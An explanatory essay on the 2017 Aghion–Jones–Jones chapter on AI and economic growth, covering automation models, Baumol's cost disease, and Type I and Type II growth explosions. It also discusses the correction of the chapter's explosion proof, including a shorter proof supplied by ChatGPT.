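# Aghion, Jones and Jones's "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" and its conditions for a singularity

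## How the 2017 paper reconciled automation with steady growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 economic theory paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines how growth changes as machines take over more of the work that people do. The three economists treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has run for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. They first ask why growth has stayed fairly steady during all that automation. Then they look for conditions under which AI would end this steadiness, either with growth rates that rise without bound or with output that becomes infinite at a finite date.

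Aghion, a professor at the Collège de France and the London School of Economics, works on creative destruction, or growth in which new products displace old ones. Benjamin Jones, of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, has studied the "burden of knowledge", the growing amount that researchers must learn before they can contribute. Charles Jones, of Stanford's Graduate School of Business, published a model in 1995 in which long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows.

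"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" began as a paper for a conference that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. According to Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Introduction* to the conference book, the organisers invited about 30 economists to set a research agenda for the next 20 years and wanted informed speculation more than finished research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) marked their conference draft "Preliminary and Incomplete". In its abstract, they wrote that growth is limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve" rather than by what people already do well. In the October 2017 working paper, they wrote only that this "may be" so. The University of Chicago Press published the final version in May 2019 as chapter 9 of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019).

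### Steady growth and Zeira's model

Part of a country's income goes to people for their work (the labour share), and the rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital (the capital share). In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed some regularities of twentieth-century growth that any theory ought to explain. In Jones and Romer's (2010) version of the list, output per worker and capital per worker grow at sustained rates, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output and the two income shares stay roughly stable. The United States fits this description well for most of the twentieth century.

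Growth theory also needs an account of ideas. A design for a better engine, unlike the engine itself, can serve any number of factories at once. Doubling the workers and machines can double output with existing ideas, so output more than doubles if the stock of ideas grows too. In the equations below, A stands for this shared technology, K for capital, L for labour and Y for output.

The chapter's starting point is a model by the economist Joseph Zeira. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied innovations that reduce the need for labour but raise the need for capital, and used them to explain why incomes differ so much between countries. Aghion and colleagues take a simple version. Firms make output by combining many tasks. Workers do each task until someone automates it, and from then on capital does it. Zeira's tasks combine in the way that economists call Cobb–Douglas,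 which means that each task keeps a fixed share of total spending however cheap or expensive it becomes. Adding up the tasks gives

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where α is the combined weight of the automated tasks, and also the capital share.

If technology improves at rate g, output per worker in this model grows in the long run at g/(1−α). The formula divides g by 1−α because better technology raises output, some of the extra output is invested in new machines, and those machines raise output again. This effect is stronger when machines do more tasks. If g is 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when α is one third, 2% when it is one half, and 10% when it is nine tenths.

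Two centuries of automation should have raised both the growth rate and the capital share, but Kaldor's regularities show neither rising. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had proposed one explanation in 2016, a model in which research can either automate an old task or invent a new one for people to do. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the fraction of tasks that are automated stays constant, and the growth rate and capital share can too.

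### Baumol's cost disease

Aghion and colleagues keep the set of tasks fixed and change how the tasks combine. Their approach draws on Baumol's cost disease, an idea that goes back to William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). Suppose factories get steadily more productive and orchestras do not. Orchestras still have to pay wages that keep musicians from leaving for better-paid work, so the cost of a concert rises relative to the cost of a manufactured good. If people keep wanting concerts, a growing share of their spending goes to them, and total growth slows towards the pace of productivity growth in orchestras.

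Whether spending shifts that way depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good can replace another. Suppose one good becomes 10% cheaper relative to another. If the elasticity is one, people buy about 10% more of it relative to the other good, and spending shares stay the same (the Cobb–Douglas case). If the elasticity is above one, they buy more than that and the cheaper good's share of spending rises, while if it is below one, they buy less than that and its share falls. With an elasticity below one, a good can therefore take a shrinking share of spending as the economy gets better at producing it.

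In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus had already used this elasticity to ask whether computers would make growth explode. In his model, information capital improves at 10% a year while labour stays fixed. With an elasticity of 1.25 between the two, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. With an elasticity below one, information capital's share of income and growth in output per person both fall towards zero.

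Nordhaus also looked for signs of the explosive case in American data. In consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, goods whose relative prices rose tended to take a larger share of spending, which points to an elasticity below one. The drag on growth was about a tenth of a percentage point a year or less in well-measured industries. The capital share had been rising by roughly half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would not reach 80% until around 2100. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about that capital share. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

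In Nordhaus's model, machines improve but never take over tasks that people used to do. Aghion and colleagues let machines take over such tasks, which changes the result considerably because capital can then spread through the economy even when the elasticity of substitution is below one.

### The model of goods production

The chapter has a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, and output is

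Y = A (∫ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

where Xᵢ is the amount of task i. (The printed chapter has ρ > 0 here, a misprint that Charles Jones has corrected in an annotated copy.) The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1−ρ), so a negative ρ puts it below one. At ρ = −1, the value in all the worked numbers that follow unless another is given, the elasticity is one half. Each task is then a weak link: if the economy has very little of one task, output is low however plentiful the others are.

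Let β be the fraction of tasks that capital does. The model spreads capital evenly over those tasks, so each gets K/β, and spreads labour evenly over the rest, so each gets L/(1−β). Putting these amounts into the first equation gives

Y = A [β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The model's other assumptions come from the textbook growth model. The number of workers is constant, a fixed fraction of output goes into new capital, and some capital wears out each year.

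In this economy the ratio of the capital share to the labour share is (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ. More automation raises this ratio, while more capital per worker lowers it because ρ is negative. As capital accumulates, automated goods become cheaper, but people do not buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so those goods take a smaller share of spending.

Accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income, while automating more tasks raises it. In an economy with 100 workers, 300 units of capital, half the tasks automated and A equal to 1, output is 300 and the capital share is 25%. Doubling the capital raises output to only about 343 and lowers the capital share to 14%. If capital stays at 300 and 60% of tasks are automated instead, output rises to 357 and the capital share to 43%. With both changes, output reaches 455 and the capital share is 27%. An economy that also accumulates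 capital can therefore automate a good deal without much change in the division of income. Whether the capital share rises or falls depends on how fast automation proceeds, which Aghion, Jones and Jones wrote that they did not know enough to model. They instead chose a path for β, the share of tasks automated, and worked out the consequences.

Aghion, Jones and Jones were surprised to find that, with an elasticity below one, automation acts like an improvement in labour combined with a thinning-out of capital. Output in this model can be written as A·F(BK, CL), where B multiplies capital and C multiplies labour as if each machine or worker had become more productive. At ρ = −1, B is 1/β² and C is 1/(1−β)², so raising the automated share β from 50% to 60% cuts B from 4 to about 2.8 and raises C from 4 to 6.25. This happens because machines have to cover more tasks, while the same workers are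 concentrated in fewer tasks, which are the ones holding output back. With an elasticity above one, automation instead acts like an improvement in capital.

Automation raises output only when each automated task is getting more capital than each remaining task gets labour, because automating another task then replaces scarce labour with plentiful capital.

### The ceiling on output

If capital grows without limit while β and A stay fixed, the capital term in the equation shrinks toward zero because K has a negative exponent. With ρ = −1 and A = 1, output approaches L/(1−β)² but never exceeds it, however much is invested.

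| Tasks automated | Ceiling on output | Capital that brings output to half the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4L | L |
| 90% | 100L | 81L |
| 99% | 10,000L | 9,801L |

In this model, the ceiling on output rises very steeply as the last tasks are automated, but it stays finite until all of them are. When 99% of tasks are automated, the remaining 1% still limit output, but the ceiling is 10,000 times the output of an economy with no automation. An economy that automates 99% of its tasks overnight does not reach that ceiling immediately, because it first has to build thousands of times more capital (right-hand column).

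The ceiling is also very sensitive to ρ. At ρ = −4, an elasticity of one fifth, the ceiling is about 18L with 90% automation and about 316L with 99%. At ρ = −0.25, an elasticity of four fifths, it is 100,000L with 90% automation. The chapter has no estimate of how strongly the weak links limit output, a question that later became a main subject of dispute.

### A path with steady growth

Automation and steady growth can fit together if the ceiling rises at a steady pace. Suppose that each year engineers automate a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. The share of tasks left to people then shrinks exponentially towards zero without reaching it, and C, the multiplier on labour, grows at a constant rate.

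When ρ = −1, C equals 1/(1−β)², so if 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, C grows at 2% a year. Output growth approaches the same 2%, even with a constant number of workers and no other technical progress. If no tasks are automated at the start, machines do about 63% of them after a century and 99% after about 460 years.

The capital share on this path settles at the capital–output ratio raised to the power ρ. If the economy invests 21% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, the ratio settles at 0.21/(0.02 + 0.05) = 3, and the capital share settles at one third. Workers keep two thirds of all income even as the fraction of tasks they do shrinks toward zero. Aghion and colleagues ran a similar simulation, with C growing at 2% a year, and also found that the capital share levels off around a third. Any given group of automated tasks, such as farming, takes an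 ever smaller share of spending, and the automated sector as a whole holds its share only because new tasks keep joining it.

This is close to Kaldor's picture, but it needs several conditions.

- The elasticity has to be below one.
- Automation has to follow the right path, always taking the same fraction of what is left.
- It also must not go too fast for investment to keep up. With the numbers above the limit works out at 8% of the remaining tasks a year; beyond it capital becomes the scarce input and the capital share goes to one.
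- A has to be constant, so that automation is the only technical progress there is.

The last condition is the hardest to accept, and Aghion, Jones and Jones call it too extreme, since engineers also build better machines for tasks that machines already do. The condition is there because, by Hirofumi Uzawa's 1961 theorem, steady growth with stable shares requires technical progress that works purely like an improvement in labour. Automation meets this requirement in the long run, because B approaches 1 as β does, while C keeps growing. General improvements in A do not meet it, because they multiply capital as well.

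In their second simulation, Aghion, Jones and Jones let A grow at 2% a year and chose the pace of automation that would hold the capital share constant for 150 years. The growth rate then rose faster and faster. They conclude that, in general, combining automation with growth in A tends to raise the growth rate, the capital share, or both. Their third simulation alternates 30 years of automation with 30 years of none, while A grows at 0.4% a year. It can produce a period of slow growth with a high capital share, which they describe as at least superficially like recent American experience. This resemblance is not strong evidence, because they had so much freedom to choose the parameters.

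Aghion, Jones and Jones also sketched a way to drop the restriction on A. If better machines push the capital share down exactly as fast as automation pushes it up, growth is steady again. Benjamin Jones developed this idea with Xiaojie Liu in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024), which obtains steady growth from automation and better machines together. In their model, the capital share is the automated fraction divided by an index of how productive the machines are, so it stays constant when the two rise at the same rate. That balance had looked like an unreliable coincidence, but it looks less like one in Jones and Liu's 2022 draft, where firms choose how much research to put into each kind of progress and steady growth can still emerge.

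### Capital shares and robots

Besides these models, the chapter has a long discussion of firms, with conjectures that AI will flatten hierarchies, encourage outsourcing and make rivals' products easier to copy. It also presents data on the capital share, one possible sign of accelerating automation. The American capital share has risen since at least 2000, with increases in many industries, including farming, construction, chemicals, car making, telecommunications and retail. The main exceptions are education, health and government, where capital shares fell substantially between 1950 and 1980 and have been flat or slightly rising since 1990.

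Car makers are the natural test case because they bought more than 56% of all new industrial robots in 2014, while the next largest buyer, computers and electronics, bought under 12%. In the wider transport equipment industry, the capital share rose substantially in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but it has fallen since 1995 in Italy and the United Kingdom.

Aghion and colleagues then plotted the change in each American industry's capital share from 2004 to 2014 against the change in its stock of robots relative to value added, and found little correlation. They cite a more formal study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, covering 1993 to 2007, which also found no systematic link between robots and income shares, but found that robots were associated with higher labour productivity.

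The missing correlation between robots and the capital share is weak evidence against the model, and the rise in the capital share since 2000 is weak evidence for it. Robots were still a small part of the capital stock, and they are only one kind of automation. Market power, the growth of highly profitable "superstar" firms and changes in union membership also move the capital share, and Aghion, Jones and Jones call for a much more careful analysis before anyone draws conclusions. In their model, automation raises the share and cheaper automated goods lower it, so it could move either way.

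## Full automation and the two types of growth explosion

In the model of goods production, technology (A) is either constant or grows at a rate fixed in advance. But machines already do parts of research, and Aghion and colleagues mention typing papers, gathering data, solving mathematical problems and sequencing genomes. They apply the same model of tasks to the discovery of ideas and ask what happens when machines do more of these tasks, and eventually all of them.

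### Automating part of research

To isolate the effect of research, they let goods depend only on ideas and workers, so that Y = AL. New ideas arrive according to

Ȧ = A^φ (∫ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

where Ȧ is the rate at which A rises and Xᵢ is the amount of research task i. The parameter φ (phi) captures how existing knowledge affects discovery. When φ is above 0, past ideas make the next ones easier to find. When it is below 0, they make the next ones harder to find, perhaps because researchers took the easy ones first.

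If machines do a fraction β of the research tasks and S researchers do the rest, the equation becomes Ȧ = A^φ F(BK, CS), with the same multipliers B and C as in goods production.

If β rises once and then stays constant, the extra automation has only a one-time effect on C. With an elasticity below one, the scarcer input limits research, and as capital accumulates that input is researchers, so F approaches CS. Going from 50% to 60% automation raises C from 4 to 6.25, as in goods production. If φ is −1, the stock of ideas ends up 25% larger than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate is unchanged. The jump in C raises growth permanently only if φ is as high as 1.

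If the elasticity is exactly one, a one-time increase in automation raises long-run growth, as in Zeira's model. If it is above one, researchers are not essential, and ordinary investment makes incomes infinite at a finite date under fairly general conditions, even without automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to treat an elasticity below one as the natural case.

Now suppose that engineers automate a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year. Then C grows steadily, and ideas grow in the long run at

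g_A = (g_C + g_S)/(1−φ)

where g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers and g_C is the growth rate of C, the boost that each researcher gets from concentrating on fewer tasks. Charles Jones's 1995 model has the same formula without g_C, so growth there ultimately needs a growing population. Here automation might do instead. With g_C at 2%, a constant number of researchers and φ = −1, the formula gives 2%/2, or 1% a year.

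The formula in that example holds only while capital per person grows faster than C, since otherwise machines become the scarce input in research. Aghion and colleagues mention this condition in a footnote and add that it holds, for example, when φ is above 0. With φ = −1 and a constant population, output and capital would grow at 1% while C grows at 2%. Research would run short of machines and growth would fade, unless capital grew faster for some other reason, such as automation in goods production. With φ = 0.5, the formula gives 4% growth, so capital stays ahead of C. In this version of the model, then, automation cannot fully replace population growth if ideas are getting harder to find.

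The pace of automation is also an assumption. In slides on the chapter, Aghion and colleagues note that automation is set outside the model and happens at "just the right rate", and they ask whether population growth might be needed to drive it.

### Type I and Type II explosions

Writers on AI have used "singularity" in several senses, and the chapter distinguishes two. In a Type I growth explosion, growth rates rise without bound but remain finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

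Aghion and colleagues read the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as predicting Type I. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected machines of more than human intelligence to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Type II is a reasonable reading, because infinitely many such steps fit into a finite time if they shorten fast enough. But Vinge described an "exponential runaway" beyond human control and did not claim that output would become infinite. The Type I label fits Kurzweil better than the Type II label fits Vinge. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, dated the singularity to 2045. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, explained that he was comparing it to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and did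 not mean anything infinite.

The mathematics of Type II is older than Vinge's article. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a community of computer scientists that includes machines. Yearly spending adds machines to the community, and a larger community makes computing power get cheaper faster. In one of his cases, if computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, the community becomes infinitely large after about 11 years. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point, and he instead predicted at least a hundredfold growth.

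The economist Philip Trammell thinks Type II is a useful category even though nothing physical can become infinite. In *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (2023), written for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, he replies that eternal exponential growth and eternally constant output are presumably impossible too. Economists still use exponential growth because it describes the economy well over some stretch of time. In the same way, the two types describe when AI should make growth accelerate and roughly how sharply. This is a sound defence of the classification, but the classification cannot determine how far growth would get before the equations failed.

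### When machines make all the goods

In Example 1, machines do every task in goods production from some date onwards. Labour no longer limits output, and

Y = AK

so A is now output per unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output, a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year and A grows at rate g, output grows at

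g + sA − δ

If the investment and depreciation rates are 21% and 5%, as on the steady-growth path, and A starts at one third and grows at 2% a year, output growth starts at 2 + 7 − 5 = 4% a year. After 35 years A has doubled and output growth is about 11%. It is about 25% after 70 years and about 53% after 105 years. Growth keeps speeding up, but output is finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion.

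A also doesn't have to grow exponentially. Trammell pointed out that the explosion is still Type I if a constant number of human researchers keep finding ideas, even as ideas get harder to find. With φ = −1, for example, A would grow only in proportion to the square root of time, but it would still eventually pass any given level, and the growth rate of output would rise with it.

The assumption of a fixed investment rate is more questionable. The economist Seth Benzell, who also reviewed the chapter for The Unjournal, objected that automation could reduce saving. Young workers save for retirement out of their wages, so if automation shifts income from them to older owners of capital, who spend it, the economy may invest less. In some of his own models, the effect is large enough to lower output. Trammell and Korinek doubt that a fall in saving could stop the explosion in Example 1 if A keeps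 growing exponentially, because the return on investment becomes so high that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough.

Land and other natural resources change the result more. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where machines replace all labour but land still earns 5% of income. Long-run growth is then g/0.05, or 20 times g. If g is 1% a year, output grows at a steady 20%, compared with 1.5% when capital's share is one third. Strictly speaking, this is not an explosion of either type, but the economy would still double in under four years, so the absence of an explosion may mean little in practice.

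### When machines do all the research

Example 2 turns this around: people still make all the goods, but machines do all the research. New ideas then depend on capital and existing ideas,

Ȧ = K A^φ

Capital grows with output, and output grows with ideas, so a simpler equation puts A in the place of K:

Ȧ = A^(1+φ)

To solve it, divide both sides by A^(1+φ) and integrate from the starting value A₀. For φ other than 0 the result is

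A = (A₀^(−φ) − φt)^(−1/φ)

When φ is positive, the expression in brackets falls to zero at t = 1/(φA₀^φ), and A becomes infinite at that time. With φ = 0.5 and A₀ = 1, this happens at t = 2.

| Time | A if φ = 0.5 | A if φ = 0 | A if φ = −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | infinite | 7.4 | 4 |

With φ = 0.5, the first quadrupling takes one unit of time, the next takes half a unit, the one after that a quarter, and so on, so infinitely many quadruplings take two units in total. At φ = 0 growth is exponential, and below 0 the growth rate falls over time.

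This example measures time in units that make A's initial growth rate 100% per unit, rather than in years. If growth started at 2% a year instead, the blow-up would come after 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years, or after 500 years with φ = 0.1. A Type II explosion can therefore be a long way off, and growth would look ordinary for most of the wait.

The simple equation leaves out the time needed to build research machines. With investment included and depreciation ignored, the growth rate of ideas times the growth rate of capital equals A^φ (in suitable units). Ideas eventually grow faster than capital, because if both grew at the same rate, that rate would have to be constant for capital but rising for ideas, which is a contradiction. The square of the growth rate of ideas therefore eventually exceeds A^φ, so the growth rate itself exceeds A^(φ/2). This is again a positive power of A, so A still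 becomes infinite at a finite date. The printed proof omits the word "eventually", which Charles Jones has added in his annotated copy.

Output becomes infinite even though people still do every task in goods production, because, under the assumption that Y = AL, each new idea makes every worker more productive at every task. If better ideas helped with only some tasks, the others would hold output back.

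Any explosion in Example 2 also requires φ to be above 0. But the chapter cites several studies suggesting that innovation has been getting harder on average, which is consistent with a low φ.

Ideas might get harder to find for two reasons, and only the second clearly applies to machines. The first is Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge, a human limit that arises because no one can master more than a small part of what is known. An AI that could take in far more might escape this limit. The second, which economists call fishing out, is that there may be fewer good ideas left to find. Aghion and colleagues argue that AI may overcome the limits of human researchers but does not change which ideas are left to find.

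Estimates of φ from human research mix the two. If part of the measured slowdown comes from the burden of knowledge, φ would be higher for machine researchers than these estimates suggest, but the chapter doesn't indicate how much higher, or whether it would be above 0. A low φ also limits growth less when machines make the goods as well, as in Example 3.

### Self-improving AI and the limits of physical work

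In the first two examples, superintelligence is a by-product of automation. Futurists usually tell the story the other way round. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Example 4 follows this version. It divides tasks into cognitive and physical ones, each with its own level of productivity, and lets an AI improve itself according to

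Ȧ_cognitive = A_cognitive^(1+ω)

This is the simple equation from Example 2 with ω in place of φ. If ω is above 0, machine intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. The fishing-out problem applies here too, since improvements to an AI program may get harder to find.

An intelligence explosion can affect the rest of the economy in two ways. The first is directly through production, but output becomes infinite this way only if physical tasks are not essential (an elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive tasks of one or more). Aghion and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential, in which case the direct effect may be modest.

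The other way is through research on physical technology. The chapter makes the pace of that research proportional to a positive power of A_cognitive, so as intelligence explodes, progress at physical tasks becomes unboundedly fast, and so does output growth. Example 4 therefore needs both a self-improving AI and for thinking to be enough to make physical work arbitrarily productive. The equation simply assumes the second condition. Aghion and colleagues say in a footnote that one could instead cap A_physical.

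Laws of nature may impose such a maximum, and when tasks are essential, output depends on the ones that improve least. Computing speed rose by a factor of roughly 10^11 between 1943, when the code-breaking machine Colossus performed about 500,000 operations per second, and 2016, when the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer reached 9 × 10^16. Power plants improved only modestly over the same period, and Carnot's theorem limits how much of their heat any engine can turn into work.

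Suppose a superintelligence makes half of all tasks infinitely productive but cannot improve the other half. With ρ = −1, output becomes only four times as large, even after all labour and capital move to the second half. If a constant number of people do these remaining tasks, output stays under a ceiling like the one that unautomated tasks impose. If machines do them, the economy can keep growing by building more machines. With the numbers from Example 1, A would rise from 1/3 to 4/3 and stay there, and growth would settle at 28 − 5 = 23% a year. A physical limit on productivity can therefore prevent both types of explosion and still allow growth many times faster than today's.

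Aghion and colleagues use computing as a cautionary example, because economic growth has not accelerated despite enormous gains in computing speed. Charles Jones repeats the point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), noting that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, without making us 100 million times more productive. This is good evidence that a huge improvement in one input can leave growth unchanged. It is weaker evidence about AI that could take over most kinds of work, because computers left people to do most of the other tasks.

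### Creative destruction

The last obstacle concerns incentives. Companies pay for research because a successful new product earns profits until a better one displaces it. If AI shortens that period, the research is worth less to them.

The chapter's appendix models this by splitting each innovation into two steps. First, a new general-purpose technology appears as a by-product of using the previous one, at a rate μ that AI can increase. Human researchers then have to invent a product that uses the technology. If n people do research and each succeeds at rate λ, an innovation takes 1/μ + 1/(λn) years on average.

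With n fixed, a faster first step would mean faster growth. But Aghion and colleagues argue that as μ goes to infinity, the reward for inventing a product falls to zero because a successor replaces it immediately. People stop doing research, the second step never happens, and growth falls to zero.

The equations in the appendix do not give this result, because in them the owner of the current product keeps earning profits while researchers work on its replacement. Even when the next technology appears immediately, a new product is still profitable until someone finishes the one after it. As μ goes to infinity, research therefore settles at the same positive level as in the appendix's basic model without AI, and growth continues.

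Getting zero requires assuming that a new technology immediately wipes out the old product's profits. A product that earns 1 a year is then worth 1/(r + μ), where r is the interest rate and μ is the average number of new technologies per year. At an interest rate of 5%, that is about 6.7 if new technologies come every ten years on average, 0.95 if they come every year and 0.08 if they come every month. Under this assumption, human research would indeed stop.

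Aghion and colleagues add two remarks that weaken their conclusion further. If machines can also do the second step, growth no longer depends on rewarding human researchers and can become explosive again. And if speeding up the first step costs money, no one has a reason to pay for it once human research is disappearing, so μ would not go to infinity. A footnote to the second remark allows that AI might instead generate new technologies at ever lower cost, in which case growth falls to zero after all.

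## An explosion with only part of the work automated, and the repair of its proof

In Examples 1 and 2, machines do every task in goods production or every task in research. In Example 3 they do only some of the tasks in each, and output can still become infinite at a finite date. Aghion and colleagues get this result by letting capital help produce ideas and ideas help produce capital, with Cobb–Douglas production functions for both goods and research.

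### The loop between capital and ideas

Goods and ideas follow

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

Ȧ = K^β S^λ A^φ

where α is the fraction of goods tasks that machines do and β is the fraction of research tasks that they do. The power σ measures how strongly ideas raise output, and λ measures how strongly researchers speed up discovery. The numbers of workers and researchers are constant, the economy invests a fixed fraction of its output, and φ is below 1. Everything then depends on one number:

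γ = σ/(1−α) × β/(1−φ)

If γ is above 1, there is a Type II explosion. If it is 1, growth settles at a constant rate. If it is below 1, growth fades unless the population grows.

The formula multiplies two effects. A 1% rise in the stock of ideas raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in new machines, which raise output again, until capital is σ/(1−α) percent higher. A 1% rise in capital speeds up research and eventually leaves the stock of ideas β/(1−φ) percent higher. The product of these two effects, γ, is the gain of the whole loop. If γ is 1.2, a 1% improvement in ideas leads to a further 1.2%, then 1.44%, and so on without end. If γ is 0.8, the rounds shrink and add up to only 5%, including the initial 1%.

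Example 2 is the special case where α = 0, β = 1 and σ = 1. Then γ = 1/(1−φ), which is above 1 exactly when φ is above 0.

If σ is still 1 and machines do a third of goods tasks, then with φ = 0, γ is 1.5β, and growth explodes if machines do more than two thirds of research. If ideas get harder to find much faster (φ = −2) and machines do 90% of research, γ is 0.3/(1−α), and growth explodes only if machines also do more than 70% of goods tasks.

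As in Example 2, the explosion can be a long way off. The table shows how long it would take to arrive in an economy whose output is growing at 2% a year, if the automated shares stay fixed, nothing depreciates, and capital and ideas already grow in their long-run proportion.

| Goods tasks automated (α) | Research tasks automated (β) | φ | γ | Years until output is infinite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
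| 1/3 | 80% | 0 | 1.2 | 800 |
| 1/3 | 100% | 0 | 1.5 | 350 |
| 80% | 90% | −2 | 1.5 | about 720 |
| 90% | 90% | −2 | 3 | about 380 |

On these paths, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the explosion. In the 800-year case, it reaches 4% with 400 years left and 20% with 80. More automation along the way would bring the explosion sooner.

All of this depends on an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. With 90% of goods tasks automated and an elasticity of one, multiplying capital by 1,000 multiplies output by about 500, and output has no ceiling. With an elasticity of one half, output in the same economy stays below 100L, and the loop stops.

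Aghion and colleagues therefore say that, with an elasticity below one, an explosion requires machines to do all the tasks. More exactly, machines must do all the tasks on at least one side, as in Examples 1 and 2. Aghion and colleagues also call an elasticity below one the natural case, so Example 3 is weak evidence that partial automation would be enough in practice. But an elasticity only slightly below one could allow a long acceleration before the ceiling mattered.

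### The faulty proof and two correct ones

The printed proof multiplies the growth rates of capital and ideas together and takes the case where ideas grow faster. After several substitutions, it concludes that the growth rate of ideas exceeds A^((γ−1)/2). This bound would be enough for an explosion, but it is false in general. In Example 2 with φ = 0.5, γ is 2, so the growth rate should exceed A^(1/2), but it rises in proportion to A^(1/4) and falls further below that bound as A grows.

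In his annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones marks the last step of the proof as wrong and thanks Philip Trammell for pointing out the error and providing a correct proof of the same threshold.

The appendix to an earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's review gives a correct proof, based on when the growth rates of capital and ideas, g_K and g_A, can both keep rising. In the chapter's notation and without depreciation, g_K rises when σg_A > (1−α)g_K, and g_A rises when βg_K > (1−φ)g_A. Both therefore rise when g_K/g_A is between (1−φ)/β and σ/(1−α), a range that exists exactly when γ > 1. If it does, the ratio eventually enters this range wherever the economy starts, and from then on g_A exceeds a positive power of A.

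Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, writes that he always suspected there was a cleaner proof and used the problem to test AI models. On 13 December 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave him a shorter proof, which he calls elegant. His prompt already stated that the singularity occurs when γ is above 1, so the model only had to prove this condition.

The equations are awkward because K appears in the formula for its own growth, and so does A. The proof removes this with a change of variables:

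k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ)

Differentiating k gives (1−α)K^(−α) times K̇, and the K^(−α) cancels the K^α in goods production. The same thing happens with a. Leaving out depreciation, the system becomes

k̇ = c₁aⁿ and ȧ = c₂k^m

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, n = σ/(1−φ) and m = β/(1−α). Now k grows only because of a, and a only because of k. The product of the two powers, mn, is γ.

The next step is to express k in terms of a. The quickest way is to divide one equation by the other and integrate, which shows that k^(m+1) eventually grows in proportion to a^(n+1). (ChatGPT took a slightly longer route to the same relation, by differentiating ȧ again.) Putting this into the equation for ȧ gives, once a is large enough,

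ȧ ≥ C a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

for some positive constant C. The time a needs to go from a₀ to infinity is therefore at most the integral of 1/(C a^η) from a₀ to infinity, which is finite exactly when η is above 1. As in Example 2, each doubling then takes less time than the one before, whereas at η = 1 every doubling takes equally long.

η is above 1 when mn + m is greater than m + 1, which simplifies to γ = mn being above 1. With α = 1/3 and φ = 0, η is about 1.09 if machines do 80% of research and about 0.95 if they do 60%. When γ is 1 or less, there is no explosion, because the long-run relation between k and a also keeps ȧ below some constant times a^η.

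Depreciation subtracts a multiple of k from k̇. The proof sketches a correct argument that this linear drag cannot stop a feedback that is stronger than linear. Even if depreciation were so heavy that investment could only just maintain the capital stock, k would be proportional to aⁿ and ȧ to a^γ, so a would still explode when γ is above 1. Depreciation can therefore delay the explosion, but it does not change the threshold.

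Jones also asked how to recognise such a change of variables in other problems. ChatGPT answered that each equation, if you take the other variable as given, is a Bernoulli equation, a standard type that this kind of substitution makes linear.

### The Unjournal evaluations

In 2023, The Unjournal published evaluations of the chapter signed by Trammell and Seth Benzell. Trammell rated it 92 out of 100 and called it the best economics paper yet on its subject. He also counted ten mistakes, five of which he found while writing the review. None overturned the main conclusions, but he thought the mistakes made it harder to trust results that a reader had not checked.

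Trammell's main criticism was that the chapter plays down its most radical results. Example 3 implies that if machines do all the work in both goods production and research, growth always explodes, however fast ideas get harder to find. He thought this could have been the headline result, but the chapter never quite states it.

The implication is easy to check. With α = 1, capital grows at a rate proportional to A^σ. Dividing the equation for capital by the one for ideas and integrating shows that K^β eventually grows in proportion to A^(1+σ−φ). Putting this into the equation for ideas gives

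Ȧ ∝ A^(1+σ)

and φ has dropped out. If ideas are harder to find, the economy ends up with enough extra machines to make up for it. Nor does this result need an elasticity of one, because when machines do everything, no scarce human input remains. It does need better ideas to make machines more productive at every task, and the chapter's argument about physical limits questions exactly that.

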